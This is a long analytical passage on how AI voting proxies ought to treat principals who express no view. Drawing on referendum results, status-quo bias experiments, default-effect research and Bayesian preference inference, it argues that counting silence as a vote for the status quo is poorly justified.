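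The choice between abstaining and voting for the status quo matters most when the silent principals differ from the others. Ambrus and colleagues cite Fowler's warning that voluntary elections don't represent the whole public if wealthy people vote more often. With proxies, a similar gap could arise from differences in the quality of their records. If proxies predict graduates' preferences better than non-graduates', as the models in the Brazilian experiment did, abstaining when unsure would leave more non-graduates out of the count. A status-quo default would instead count them as opposing every change.

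Suppose all 400 silent principals have a preference. If more than 150 of them support the change, it has a majority among all 1,000, and abstention produces the majority's choice while the default doesn't. If 150 or fewer support it, only the default gives the right result. A designer who chooses the default to represent the whole electorate therefore assumes that at least 62.5% of the silent principals oppose the change. That may be true for a particular proposal, but silence alone doesn't establish it. Mirrored voting, which divides silent votes in the same proportions as expressed ones, rests on a different assumption about the same people.

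### What each act communicates

Two votes with the same outcome can lead to different later decisions. Suppose 200 people support a plan for a tram line, 250 oppose it, and 550 are silent. If the silent people's proxies abstain, the plan fails by 250 to 200, and its sponsors might revise the route and try again. If those proxies vote for the status quo by default, the plan fails by 800 to 200, and its sponsors would probably give up. Feddersen and Pesendorfer note that winning candidates may use election results as information when they choose policies. If they do, default votes mislead them about how many people oppose a change.

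People can misread abstention too. After the 1999 referendum, the newspaper La Stampa took the low turnout as a sign that Italians were tired of great reforms, while D'Alema criticised the boycott. The senators who wanted to abolish the quorum complained that a small group of boycotters could add every apathetic citizen to its side. A status-quo default has much the same effect, but it records the apathetic citizens as opponents.

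Default votes could protect voters who are pressured to abstain. The senators warned that where a party or union controls a community and tells people not to vote, anyone who goes to the polls reveals their disobedience. If proxies voted for everyone, no one could tell from participation who had disobeyed.

Some ballots offer a clearer way to express no preference. Nevada includes "None of these candidates" in certain elections, and India introduced a similar option after a Supreme Court decision in 2013. In the experiment by Ambrus and colleagues, adding such an option to a voluntary vote reduced the share of uninformed people who voted for a candidate from 55% to 33%. If the silent proxies in the tram vote used it, the tally would be 200 for, 250 against and 550 with no preference. However, if officials counted those 550 votes towards turnout, as Italy does with blank ballots, they could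 make a result valid by meeting a participation quorum.

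## What uncertain voters do in referendums

A designer could defend the status-quo default as a prediction. If people without a settled view tend to vote for the existing arrangement, a proxy that does so for them votes as they would have. On the reference ballot, the prediction is good enough if at least 62.5% of the silent principals oppose the change.

Several studies of real votes and survey experiments have found that uncertain people lean towards the status quo, usually by less than ten percentage points. Others have found no such lean. More commonly, uncertain people don't vote at all.

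### How often voters choose change

Referendum results don't suggest that electorates routinely refuse change. Fisher and Renwick's dataset covers national referendums held from 1990 to mid-2016 in democracies other than Switzerland. Change won a majority of votes in 69% of them, but because of quorums it passed in only 40%.

| Type of referendum | Number | Majority for change | Change passed |
|---|---|---|---|
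| Citizens' initiatives | 109 | 83 | 22 |
| All others | 159 | 103 | 84 |
| Total | 268 | 186 | 106 |

Fisher and Renwick think the public's real willingness to back change lies somewhere between the two percentages. Some quorums probably blocked changes that a majority supported. In 1999, for example, Italy's electoral roll still listed many people who had died, so true turnout may have exceeded the required half. In other cases, opponents boycotted the vote.

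The prime minister's position seems to matter a great deal. Just over half of the proposals that a prime minister supported passed, or 56% if citizens' initiatives are left out. Of the 21 proposals that prime ministers opposed, only Malta's 2011 proposal to permit divorce after four years of separation passed. Britain's vote to leave the European Union soon added another exception to these preliminary figures.

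These totals are weak evidence of how uncertain voters behave. When a prime minister opposes a change, people who follow the prime minister and people who prefer the status quo vote the same way. Governments also choose many of the questions and, as Renwick points out, want to hold only the referendums they expect to win, so a high success rate may reflect careful selection of proposals. And most people who voted in these referendums may have had firm views.

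### From the last polls to the result

Late changes in support are more informative, because undecided people have to choose by the end of the campaign. Renwick updated work by the Canadian political scientist Larry LeDuc that compared referendum results with polls taken up to a month before the vote. Support for "Yes" fell in 23 of 34 referendums and rose in 11, and the total fall was thirteen times the total rise.

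Renwick's main explanation is that uncertain voters usually stay with what they know. A reform can sound attractive to people who haven't thought about it, but they start to have doubts when they do. His examples are Britain's 2011 referendum on changing its electoral system and Ireland's 2013 referendum on abolishing its Senate.

Support for change held up or grew where other forces were stronger. Scots had made up their minds about devolution long before they voted on it in 1997, and the polls hardly moved. The largest rise came in New Zealand in 1992, when most politicians opposed electoral reform and voters were angry with them. A "Yes" there would only trigger a second referendum, so a protest vote carried little risk.

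Fisher and Renwick found a much smaller shift in the last ten days of campaigns. Across 99 referendums with polls from that period, the status quo did an average of 3.3 points better than the final polls suggested. The average falls to 1.5 points without the 19 referendums in which the polls were wrong by more than ten points. In 20 of the remaining referendums, the polls had put support for change between 45% and 55%, and the average swing to the status quo was 1.7 points.

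Even this small swing was unreliable. Fisher and Renwick's table of the closer contests lists 15 votes in which the final polls put support for change between 50% and 60%. Change won a majority in 12 of them and received at least 49% in the other three.

A rough calculation can estimate how undecided voters split if support for change falls by 1.7 points. Suppose that people who had decided before the final polls split evenly and didn't change their minds. If a fraction *u* of those who vote were undecided, and a fraction *q* of them choose change, support for change falls by *u*(0.5 − *q*). With 10% undecided, a 1.7-point fall means that about a third of them chose change and two-thirds chose the status quo. With 20% undecided, about 41.5% chose change. If every undecided voter had chosen the status quo, support for change would have fallen by 5 points in the first case and 10 in the second.

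The calculation is only illustrative, because some decided voters change their minds. Evidence from California suggests that campaigns can persuade many of them. *Ballot order effects in direct democracy elections* (Matsusaka, 2016) compares results on 242 propositions from 1958 to 2014 with the last survey by the Field Poll, a long-running Californian opinion poll. The survey overstated support by 6.0 points on average. Matsusaka suggests that supporters usually organise first, so voters hear the case for a proposition before the case against it. In 1994, support for four borrowing proposals fell by between 13 and 27 points from early April to the June election.

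Data for Progress' *What Can Ballot Initiatives Defending Abortion Rights Tell Us About Public Opinion* reports a larger gap, with conservative abortion initiatives doing 16 points worse on average than polling would suggest. The organisation, a progressive polling firm, offers status-quo bias as a possible explanation. Alternatively, people who favour a restriction in principle may dislike the particular law on the ballot.

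Survey experiments can help separate these explanations because they can change how a question describes the status quo while keeping the policy the same, which a comparison of polls and results cannot do. Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023), in *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?*, describe two sets of pilot experiments designed to measure how much of the gap comes from status-quo bias. The first set, in May 2020, surveyed about 3,000 people on government-run health care and paid family leave.

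### Changing the status quo on paper

In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording* (2017), Barber, Gordon and colleagues used that method with 1,140 respondents and five policies affecting the rights of minority groups. They randomly assigned ballot wordings that described a right as not yet existing, described it as already existing, or did not mention whether it existed.

Support for the right was about eight points lower when the wording said the right did not exist than when the wording was neutral. Saying the right existed made no significant difference compared with neutral wording. The least informed respondents reacted most strongly.

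This is good evidence that the status quo can influence a vote, since random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much in their views beforehand. But a general attachment to existing arrangements should also have raised support for rights that people thought they already had. Perhaps many people who saw the neutral wording already assumed that the right existed, so telling them that it did would have made no difference.

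Saying that a right did not exist changed the choices of a net eight people in a hundred, whereas a status-quo default would count every silent vote for the status quo, including those of people who would have chosen the same way under either wording.

An online survey question also gives people less to consider than a real campaign does. A resident who learns from the ballot paper that tenants have no right to keep pets may later hear from her neighbours, a landlords' group and a party she trusts. What she hears could strengthen or reverse her initial reaction.

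### Complicated proposals in Switzerland

*Complex Ballot Propositions, Individual Voting Behavior, and Status quo Bias* (Hessami and Resnjanskij, 2018) examines real votes on 223 Swiss federal proposals between 1981 and 2010. It uses surveys that asked eligible voters, within two weeks of each referendum, whether and how they had voted.

They measured complexity by the length of the explanation in the booklet that the government sends to every household. The law requires these texts to be short and balanced, so a long one should indicate a complicated proposal. The median explanation was about 1,500 words. Complexity had a similar effect on people who had read the booklet and people who hadn't, which suggests that the length of the text itself wasn't putting voters off.

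In a simulation based on these data, they raised complexity from the 10th percentile to the 90th. This meant increasing the explanation of each proposal from 937 words to 2,346, with a matching increase for the whole ballot. It had two opposing effects on the result:

- Greater complexity made people more likely to reject a proposal, which reduced approval by 11.8 points.
- Turnout fell by 21.6 points, and people who would have voted "No" were more likely to stay away. This raised approval among those who still voted by 6.1 points.

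Approval fell by a net 5.6 points after rounding, enough to defeat another 27 of the 223 proposals, or 12%. Without the change in who voted, the fall would have defeated another 54 instead of 27.

The surveys also asked people whether they found it difficult to imagine how the result would affect them. This difficulty is closer than booklet length to what makes a principal silent. People who reported it were 11.5 points less likely to vote and about 4.7 points more likely to reject a proposal. Hessami and Resnjanskij acknowledge that some may have exaggerated the difficulty afterwards to excuse not voting.

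Their estimates for non-voters are more favourable to the default. A survey can record how someone voted only if they took part, so Hessami and Resnjanskij used a statistical model that jointly estimates turnout and vote choice to infer what non-voters would have chosen. On average, 52.5% of voters approved a proposal, but the model estimates that only 41.7% of all citizens would have done so. Turnout was 67.8% among people who favoured a proposal and 46.8% among those who opposed it.

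These figures imply that about 30% of non-voters would have voted "Yes" and 70% would have voted "No". If the silent principals on the reference ballot had the same preferences, 120 would support the change and 280 would oppose it. The whole group would then reject the change by 530 to 470, so the default, unlike abstention, would produce the majority's choice.

That conclusion depends heavily on the model. The model can separate the decision to vote from the choice between "Yes" and "No" only if it includes a variable that affects turnout but has no direct connection with how people vote. Hessami and Resnjanskij used the closeness of the result. But they calculated closeness from the proposal's own share of "Yes" votes, and a respondent is more likely to have approved a proposal that won 70% than one that won 30%. They got similar results when they used earlier polls to calculate closeness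 for some of the proposals, but support in the polls is also connected with how people later vote.

Even if the estimate is right, a Swiss non-voter differs from a silent principal. Someone with a clear view may not vote because she is travelling or expects to lose. Her proxy might have that view on record and could vote for her without a default.

Education also affects how people respond to difficult questions. After adjusting for other differences, the model predicted that people with a university degree would be about six points more likely to approve a proposal and 11 points more likely to vote than people without one. The gap in approval grew from under three points on the simplest proposals to about eight on the most complicated. Graduates also became less willing to approve proposals as complexity increased, but less so than non-graduates. A default that casts every uncertain vote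 against change would therefore exaggerate the tendency to reject complicated proposals, which is strongest among people with less education.

Random mistakes can lower support for a proposal even if voters have no attachment to the status quo. Suppose that 70 of 100 voters would benefit from a proposal and 30 would lose from it. If everyone judges correctly, 70 approve it. If one in five voters in each group judges wrongly, 56 of the 70 beneficiaries and 6 of the 30 losers approve it, so support falls to 62. Hessami and Resnjanskij cite an argument by the economists Eichenberger and Serna that complexity harms beneficial proposals in this way. But the same error rate would raise support for a proposal that benefits only 30 voters, from 30 to 38, so random mistakes would not be a reason for a proxy to vote "No" whenever it is unsure.

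### Long ballots and tired voters

Researchers can also study uncertainty by looking at people who have to make many decisions at once. These people may run out of time or attention and choose "No" because it seems safe. *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Augenblick and Nicholson, 2016) reports evidence of this from a natural experiment.

The data came from precincts in San Diego County between 1992 and 2002. Neighbours in different districts voted on the same state propositions, but some had an extra contest for a local or state office first, which moved all the propositions one place down their ballot. As Matsusaka summarises the result, each extra place reduced the share of "Yes" votes by 0.12 points. By that estimate, 25 extra contests would lower a proposition's "Yes" share by 3 points.

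Augenblick and Nicholson estimated that without choice fatigue, 6% of the propositions they studied would have passed instead of failing, and abstentions would have fallen by 8%. The changed outcomes show that a small effect can decide close contests, but they don't mean that most tired voters choose "No". Tired voters also used other shortcuts, such as choosing the first candidate on a list.

Matsusaka found no reliable evidence that a proposition does worse because it comes later on the ballot, but politicians think it does. In 2012, allies of California's governor, Jerry Brown, changed the law so that his tax proposal would be listed first of 11 propositions.

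Past results could make ballot position seem to affect approval even if it doesn't, since officials have often put popular types of proposition near the top. Matsusaka avoided this problem by studying Texas, where officials have drawn lots for the order since 1986. Across 240 propositions, the correlation between position and approval was −0.01. Approval fell by 0.03 points with each place further down the ballot, too little to distinguish from chance. If that estimate is right, only one of the defeated propositions would have passed had it been listed first.

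In California, Matsusaka used the Field Poll to measure what voters wanted before they saw the ballot, then compared how support changed for propositions at different ballot positions. He estimated a loss of 0.07 points for each place down the ballot, but the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 0.31 to a gain of 0.17. The San Diego estimate of 0.12 lies inside that range.

The two studies also measured different things. In San Diego, an additional contest moved every proposition further down the ballot, whereas Matsusaka tested whether the order of the propositions mattered. People might tire after voting for a long list of officials without getting noticeably more tired from one proposition to the next. An additional contest might also bring in different voters or change how people think about the propositions.

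Matsusaka found lower support on longer ballots. For each additional proposition, support across the ballot averaged about 0.4 percentage points lower in Texas and 0.3 lower in California. Voters may tire, resent being asked so many questions, or study a few propositions and reject the rest. Longer ballots may also contain more weak proposals. Ballot length was not assigned at random, so the data cannot settle the reason.

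Stutzer, Baltensperger and Meier (2019), in *Overstrained Citizens?*, found no such pattern in Switzerland. They combined official results with surveys from 1981 to 2015 and compared people who faced different numbers of cantonal (regional) proposals alongside the federal ones. More proposals did not consistently make voters more likely to choose the status quo. There was even some sign that people who had faced many federal proposals in the previous year were more willing to approve new ones.

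When voters faced many federal and cantonal proposals on the same day, they knew less about the federal ones and left more of those questions blank. Some overloaded voters responded by expressing no preference.

Stutzer and colleagues don't treat their result as refuting the Californian evidence. Switzerland spreads its votes over several days each year, whereas a Californian may face dozens of decisions on one day. Personal proxies could make ballots longer than those in either place, but a proxy does not get tired. If fatigue makes people vote "No" at the end of a long ballot, a proxy that copies this behaviour would preserve a problem it could remove.

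The Swiss findings on complexity and ballot length are more compatible than they first appear. In Hessami and Resnjanskij's model, voters are more likely to reject a complicated proposal, but a complicated ballot also keeps potential "No" voters from voting. A longer ballot could therefore make individual voters less certain while barely changing the result.

### Rejecting an argument or choosing a default

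A person can vote "No" for reasons unrelated to keeping things as they are. Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz, in *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (2018), argue that uninformed voters do not start out preferring "No". They think arguments against a proposal have more influence because people weigh negative information more heavily.

Two survey experiments supported this explanation. Arguments against a ballot initiative increased the number of "No" votes, while arguments in favour didn't increase the number of "Yes" votes. Both this explanation and status-quo bias predict that support will fall during a campaign, but they have different implications for a proxy. If people vote "No" because an opponent has given them a reason, the proxy would need evidence beyond its principal's silence to determine whether the principal heard that reason and found it persuasive.

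The decline in support between Californian polls and elections fits this account, particularly if opponents start campaigning later. Barber's experiment is harder to explain this way, because respondents reacted to a description of the existing law without a hostile campaign. Both processes may operate, and their relative influence may depend on how much campaigning people have seen.

People may also judge a complicated proposal by its worst part. *All or Nothing* used real measures from the 2022 American midterm elections, each with several provisions, and randomly varied how respondents were asked about them. Respondents gave extra weight to provisions they disliked, most strongly on the most complex and least politically divisive issue. If this holds more widely, a voter might like four parts of a drainage plan but reject it because of the fifth. A proxy that knows about that objection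 has evidence of the voter's view and doesn't need to use a default.

Many uncertain voters can also rely on general political beliefs. *Ballot Box Representation* (2024) uses California data to argue that people can choose the side of a proposition that reflects their ideology, and that political information makes them better at it. Someone who has never considered a particular tax may still know whether she generally favours higher public spending. Her proxy could use the same information to estimate her vote, but knowing only her party usually wouldn't make it confident enough.

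Texas provides a further reason to doubt a general habit of voting "No". The average Texas proposition in Matsusaka's data won 63.4% of votes. These propositions are often technical amendments to the state constitution, usually decided in years without a major election, so poorly informed voters might be expected to choose the status quo. Obscure proposals can therefore still win, though the people who turn out in such elections may be unusually well informed.

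Voters who know little about a proposal may be influenced by who made it. Between 1958 and 2014, Californian voters approved 72% of proposals from the legislature and 37% of those that citizens put on the ballot. Legislators must first agree among themselves, so their proposals may simply be more popular. A voter who knows this could reasonably treat the legislature's approval as evidence for a proposal, but a proxy that defaults to the status quo would ignore it.

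### What these effects would do to the reference ballot

None of these studies measured silent principals, but their estimates can show how far the default goes beyond the behaviour they found. The table applies four of these estimates to the reference ballot, assuming at first that all 400 silent principals vote. The first two rows start with an even split and reduce support by the amount each study found. The third uses the two-to-one split calculated from the late swing in the polls, and the fourth uses the modelled preferences of Swiss non-voters.

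| Basis for the silent votes | Silent votes, for–against | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss voters who found the choice difficult (4.7 points lower) | 181–219 | Passes, 531–469 |
| Barber and colleagues' wording experiment (8 points lower) | 168–232 | Passes, 518–482 |
| Undecided voters splitting two to one for the status quo | 133–267 | Fails, 483–517 |
| Modelled Swiss non-voters (30% in favour) | 120–280 | Fails, 470–530 |
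| Status-quo default | 0–400 | Fails, 350–650 |

The estimates differ on whether the change would pass, so the default could sometimes produce the same result as silent principals' own votes. But even then, it would turn a narrow defeat into an overwhelming one. Compared with an even split, the default lowers support among silent principals by 50 points, about six times the effect in Barber's experiment. To justify that as a prediction, a designer would need to show that nearly all silent principals would choose the status quo, and none of these studies found anything close to that.

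The table also leaves out that uncertain people tend not to vote. In the Swiss surveys that Stutzer and colleagues used, about 70% of people who could name both the title and the content of a federal proposal said they had voted on it, compared with about 30% of those who could name neither. If 30% of the silent principals voted and 42% of those supported the change, they would add about 50 votes for it and 70 against, and it would pass by 400 to 320. If all 120 voted against it, it would narrowly fail, by 370 to 350.

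A fixed default could also defeat changes that real electorates have approved by comfortable margins. In Fisher and Renwick's table of 34 referendums in which final polls put change between 40% and 60%, change won a majority in 14. Its highest share was 60.3%, in Ireland's 2012 vote on the European stability treaty. Adding default votes for the status quo equal to 21% of the votes cast would have reversed all 14 results. Silent principals would then account for only about 17% of all votes counted. By comparison, the average late swing to the status quo in close contests was 1.7 points.

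## What a voter's silence reveals

Even if a status-quo default poorly predicts how silent voters would vote, a designer can argue that their silence is evidence that they are content with the status quo. On this view, a resident who wanted her street closed to cars would have told her proxy, so if she hasn't, she is probably happy with it as it is. Many people do keep defaults they are free to change, but whether that shows they like the default depends on why they keep it.

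Researchers have four main explanations for why people keep a default. Leaving it takes effort and attention. People may think that whoever set the default is recommending it. They may treat it as a reference point and give more weight to what they would lose by leaving it than to what they would gain, which psychologists call loss aversion. Or they may be content with it. Silence is direct evidence that a voter wants to keep things as they are only if the voter is content with the default.

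### When switching costs nothing

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, some students had inherited money and chose among several investments. Others had inherited a portfolio already largely in one of those investments, and could move the money at no significant cost. Across the questions, an option was usually most popular when it was the existing arrangement, less popular when the question mentioned no existing arrangement, and least popular when a different option was the existing arrangement.

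If a share *N* of students chose an option in the neutral version, about 0.83*N* chose it when another option was the status quo, and about 0.17 + 0.83*N* chose it when it was the status quo. An even split between two options would therefore become about 59% to 41% in favor of the status quo. The bias was weaker when students had a stronger preference.

Effort explains little of this, because the students had the options in front of them and switching took no extra work. Loss aversion does not fully explain it either, since the bias also appeared in questions that did not describe gains and losses, such as the choice of a car's colour. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest that in two of the questions, students may have assumed that an earlier decision-maker had a good reason for the existing choice. *Revisiting status quo bias* reports that a repeat of four of the original scenarios, with two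 groups of just over 300 Americans each, strongly supported the bias in three of the scenarios.

The pattern may mean that 17% of students took whichever option was the status quo, while the other 83% chose as they would have without one. If so, most people who keep an existing option prefer it, which supports the default. But all these students had read a question and answered it, which a silent voter may not have done.

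Samuelson and Zeckhauser also examined a pension scheme for American college teachers. Every year, members could change at no cost how they divided new contributions between a fund of mostly bonds and loans and a fund of shares. Only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so, although the average member had belonged for 12 years and almost all knew that they could. Only a third thought their original division had been an informed choice, and a quarter called it a guess. Very few had a particular reason for leaving it alone. Someone who saw only the scheme's records could easily mistake an old guess for a settled preference.

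### Effort and delay

In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When people had to sign up to be donors, 42% did, but 82% remained donors when they were enrolled unless they opted out. With no default, 79% chose to donate. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can explain little of the 40-point gap between opt-in and opt-out.

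Outside the laboratory, effort probably matters more. Johnson and Goldstein compared four European countries where people had to opt in to organ donation with seven where they had to opt out. The highest consent rate in the first group was 27.5%, in the Netherlands, and the lowest in the second was 85.9%, in Sweden. They thought the difference was larger than in their experiment partly because real decisions required filling in forms, making phone calls and sending letters. The Dutch authorities had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a country of 15.8 million, without changing the consent rate.

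Organ donation in the United States shows how misleading silence can be. In a poll that Johnson and Goldstein cite, 85% of Americans approved of donation, but only 28% had signed a donor card. Most of the other 72% therefore approved of donation and shouldn't be counted as opponents, although approving is a weaker commitment than offering one's own organs.

Doctors and families seem to treat silence as weak evidence too. Under opt-out laws, relatives can still object, and doctors may hesitate to rely on a default. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that making donation the default raised actual donations by only about 16%. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020) concluded that consent, donation and transplant rates are higher under opt-out policies, but that the policy is one influence among many. A default vote gets no such check, because officials count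 it like any other vote.

A principal who stays silent because answering takes effort may have decided it wasn't worth the trouble, or may have kept putting it off. Her proxy can't infer which side she is on from either reason. Choi, Laibson and Madrian studied pension enrolment when employers made new staff choose whether to join. Within months, the staff reached a pattern of saving that would have taken three years to develop if they had been free to delay the decision. Much of the silence when staff can delay therefore comes from people who would eventually act, and a ballot closes before they do.

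Some people stay silent because they have no view. When Virginia required people to answer a question about organ donation, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided.

### Defaults as advice

In 2006, Craig McKenzie and colleagues tested whether defaults carry an implied recommendation. Participants who imagined setting a policy on organ donation tended to choose the default that matched their own attitudes. Others learned only which default a policymaker had chosen, and inferred from it what the policymaker thought people ought to do. It can therefore be reasonable to treat a default as advice.

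A voter who stays silent because she takes the default as advice is deferring to whoever set it. Her silence is some evidence that she trusts them, but it isn't evidence of what she thinks about the ballot question. A company that applies one default to every ballot hasn't considered any particular question, so a voter who takes the default as advice to reject a new drainage charter is relying on a judgement that nobody has made.

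### Defaults as reference points

In a 2011 study of reference points, Isaac Dinner, Johnson, Goldstein and a fourth researcher asked people to imagine that a contractor had fitted their home with either energy-saving or traditional light bulbs, which they could keep or replace. People tended to keep the bulbs that were already there. The default also tended to make them think first of reasons for keeping those bulbs. When the researchers changed the order in which people considered the two kinds, the default had less effect.

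Someone who keeps the bulbs out of loss aversion does prefer them, but might have preferred the other kind if the contractor had fitted those. A voter already lives under the existing law, so if she dreads losing it, she has a view on the ballot question, whether or not her proxy should honour a view formed that way. Loss aversion cannot explain the silence of a resident who has never heard of the proposal, because she has not compared it with anything.

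### How much the effect varies

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. When people chose between two options, making one the default raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. Across all the results, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, but effects varied very widely. Forty-six results showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and in two, making an option the default made people less likely to choose it.

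Jachimowicz and colleagues report that defaults had more influence when people were likely to see them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. They do not report that ease strengthens a default, and Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* describes the findings as "partial support" for the theory that recommendation, the existing state of affairs and ease all matter. The studies they compared also differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

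A later dispute has cast doubt on averages of this kind. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and after correcting for this, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) estimated the average at 0.04 in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes another reanalysis that put the average at −0.01.

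Those corrections cover every kind of nudge, from reminders to redesigned menus, so they don't show that defaults have no effect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that an average over such different studies means little. Maier's group agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the differences between studies matter. In the analysis of defaults alone, a standard adjustment for missing studies raised the estimate from 0.68 to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution, however, because tests for publication bias can mislead when results vary so much.

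For a company that sells voting proxies, the variation matters more than the average. In some settings most people who stay with a default want it, and in others most would have stayed with any default. The company would have to find out which is true of its own customers.

### Inferring the silent vote on the reference ballot

How to interpret silence on a ballot depends on whether one side is more likely to be silent than the other. Suppose for now that all 1,000 principals on the reference ballot have a view. If a fraction *a* of supporters are silent, the 350 who expressed support make up the remaining 1 − *a*, so there are 350/(1 − *a*) supporters in all. The table shows four possibilities in which 350 principals express support and 250 express opposition.

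| Supporters who are silent | Opponents who are silent | All principals, for–against | Share of the silent who favour change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 58.3% | 400–600 | 12.5% |
| 30% | 50% | 500–500 | 37.5% |
| 40% | 40% | 583–417 | 58.3% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 700–300 | 87.5% |

The default picks the majority's choice only if opponents are much more likely than supporters to have kept their views to themselves.

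Contentment could produce that difference. A resident who hates the traffic outside her window complains about it, while one who likes being able to park there has no reason to mention it. In Hessami and Resnjanskij's model of Swiss referendums, people who opposed a proposal were more likely to stay at home than people who favoured it, and similar rates of silence would leave the two sides on the reference ballot almost level. But staying at home differs from leaving a gap in a proxy's record, and the difference could also run the other way, because people who have given up hope of changing a law may stop talking about it.

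The general condition is short. Let *y* be the fraction of all principals who express support, *s* the silent share, and *q* the fraction of silent principals who favour the change. Total support is then *y* + *sq*. If *y* is below one half, the default keeps the status quo, and a majority wants that only if *y* + *sq* is also below one half. The default therefore picks the true majority only if

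*q* < (1/2 − *y*)/*s*.

On the reference ballot, this is 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%. If *y* is above one half, the change passes despite the default votes, and a majority wants it whatever the silent principals think. If the right-hand side is greater than 1, the principals who expressed opposition are already a majority, so the default cannot be wrong.

The condition is hardest to meet when expressed support is just short of half. Suppose 48% of principals support a new speed limit, 42% oppose it and 10% are silent. The default is right only if fewer than 20% of the silent want the new limit. For a drainage charter with 30% in support, 25% opposed and 45% silent, that threshold is 44%. A designer would need much stronger evidence that silent principals are content with the status quo to justify the default on the speed limit, although the default affects far fewer votes there.

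Some silent principals may have no view, in which case they should count for neither side. The more of them there are, the weaker the case for counting silence as opposition. Let *n* be the fraction of all principals who express opposition and *h* the fraction who are silent but have a view. The default matches the majority of people with views only if *q*, now measured among silent principals who have a view, is less than 1/2 − (*y* − *n*)/(2*h*). This threshold is again 37.5% if all 400 silent principals have a view, but falls to 25% if only 200 do. If 100 or fewer do, the default cannot match the majority, because even unanimous opposition among them would at most cancel the supporters' lead of 100.

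### Learning from people who refuse a default

In 2020, the economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck set out a way to recover preferences from choices that a default has influenced. Their method compares two similar groups that face opposite defaults, and relies on the people in each group who go against theirs. In the organ-donor experiment, 42% chose to donate when the default was not to, and 18% refused when the default was to donate. Together, these results suggest that 60% of people would choose the same thing under either default, while the other 40% would take whatever the default is. Of the 60%, 70% (42 out of 60) want to donate.

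The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Chance, or something like it, determines which default a person faces, so the two groups have similar preferences.
- The default can change what people choose, but not what they want.
- Nobody rejects an option because it is the default.
- People who would choose the same option under both defaults really prefer it.

Even then, the method gives the preferences of only the 60%. Among everyone, the share who want to donate could be anywhere from 42% to 82%, depending on what the people who follow the default want. A researcher could narrow this range by assuming that those people have the same preferences as the others, which gives 70%. Goldin and Reck also consider ways to relax that assumption, such as comparing people with similar characteristics or using a change that makes people less susceptible to the default without changing their preferences.

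In Johnson and Goldstein's group with no default, 79% chose to donate, 37 points more than the 42% who did so when the default was not to donate. If those 37 points came from the 40% who follow defaults, more than nine in ten of those followers would have donated when left to choose, compared with 70% of the people who resist defaults. These estimates are imprecise because each group had only about 54 people, but they illustrate the danger of assuming that people who resist defaults and people who follow them want the same things.

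A proxy company could run a similar test before a trial vote on the reference ballot's question. It tells 200 of the 400 silent principals that their proxies will vote against the change unless they object, and 50 object. It tells the other 200 that their proxies will vote for the change unless they object, and 70 object. Support among the silent is then between 25% and 65%, a range that includes the break-even figure of 37.5%. If people who ignored the message have the same preferences as those who replied, 41.7% of the silent favour the change. The change would then have 517 supporters out of 1,000, and the status-quo default would produce the wrong result.

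Under an ordinary status-quo default, the proxy votes "No" for every principal who stays silent, so the company can see how many people object to a "No" vote but not how many would object to a "Yes". Experiments by McKenzie's and Dinner's groups also cast doubt on the assumption that a default doesn't change what people want. If a principal forms her opinion while reading the message, and the message influences which arguments she thinks of first, she had no earlier preference for the test to detect.

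### What an existing law shows about one resident

Rohin Shah and colleagues made a different argument in 2019, about robots that enter a place where people have already been acting. If a room contains an unbroken vase that a person could easily have knocked over, she has probably been taking care to walk around it. A robot can infer that she doesn't want it broken, although nobody has mentioned it. Their method considers each possible set of preferences, written *θ*, and asks how likely a person with those preferences would have been to leave the world in its present state, *S*. By Bayes' rule,

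P(*θ* | *S*) ∝ P(*S* | *θ*) P(*θ*),

so the preferences that best explain the present state gain probability.

A designer might extend this argument to laws, since people kept them when they could have changed them, but the inference works only if the person's preferences affected the outcome. In one of the researchers' simulations, the vase stood where the person would never have walked. It would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the method could not infer her wishes from its survival, and the robot broke it.

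A proxy can usually learn much less about a resident's preferences from an existing law than from a setting she controls herself, because most residents have little influence over most laws. Suppose a woman who likes her home at 18 degrees has a 90% chance of having set her thermostat there, and a woman who doesn't has a 10% chance. Starting from even odds, a proxy that finds the thermostat at 18 can be 90% sure that she likes it. Now suppose that a town's parking law had a 90.1% chance of surviving until today if she supports it and a 90.0% chance if she doesn't, because she is one voter among a thousand. Its survival raises the probability that she supports it from 50% to only about 50.03%. A resident who campaigned for the law helped to shape it, but her proxy would probably have a record of her view.

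The law's survival may be better evidence about the town as a whole. If it won several fair votes, most voters probably supported it at the time, and a resident picked at random probably did too. But a law can survive because officials kept it off the ballot or a repeal vote missed a quorum. Somebody has now managed to put it to a vote, which suggests that support may have weakened.

### Silence towards a ballot and silence towards software

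Voters who leave a ballot question blank, as many did with the Illinois amendment in 1994, have at least had it in front of them. Many are probably unsure or content to let others decide.

A voter who has told her AI proxy nothing about a question may have a firm view that the proxy has no record of, or she may not know that the question exists. The pension members' inaction was some evidence of what they wanted, because they knew they had a choice. If a voter does not know she has a choice, her silence shows only that the proxy's record has a gap.

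A proxy can often distinguish these cases because it has a record of whether it sent a question, and perhaps of whether the principal opened it. If she opened it without answering, she has at least seen the proposal. If she answered "don't know", that is better evidence of indecision than an unread message. Software that records all of these as "no view found" discards the best evidence it has about what her silence means.

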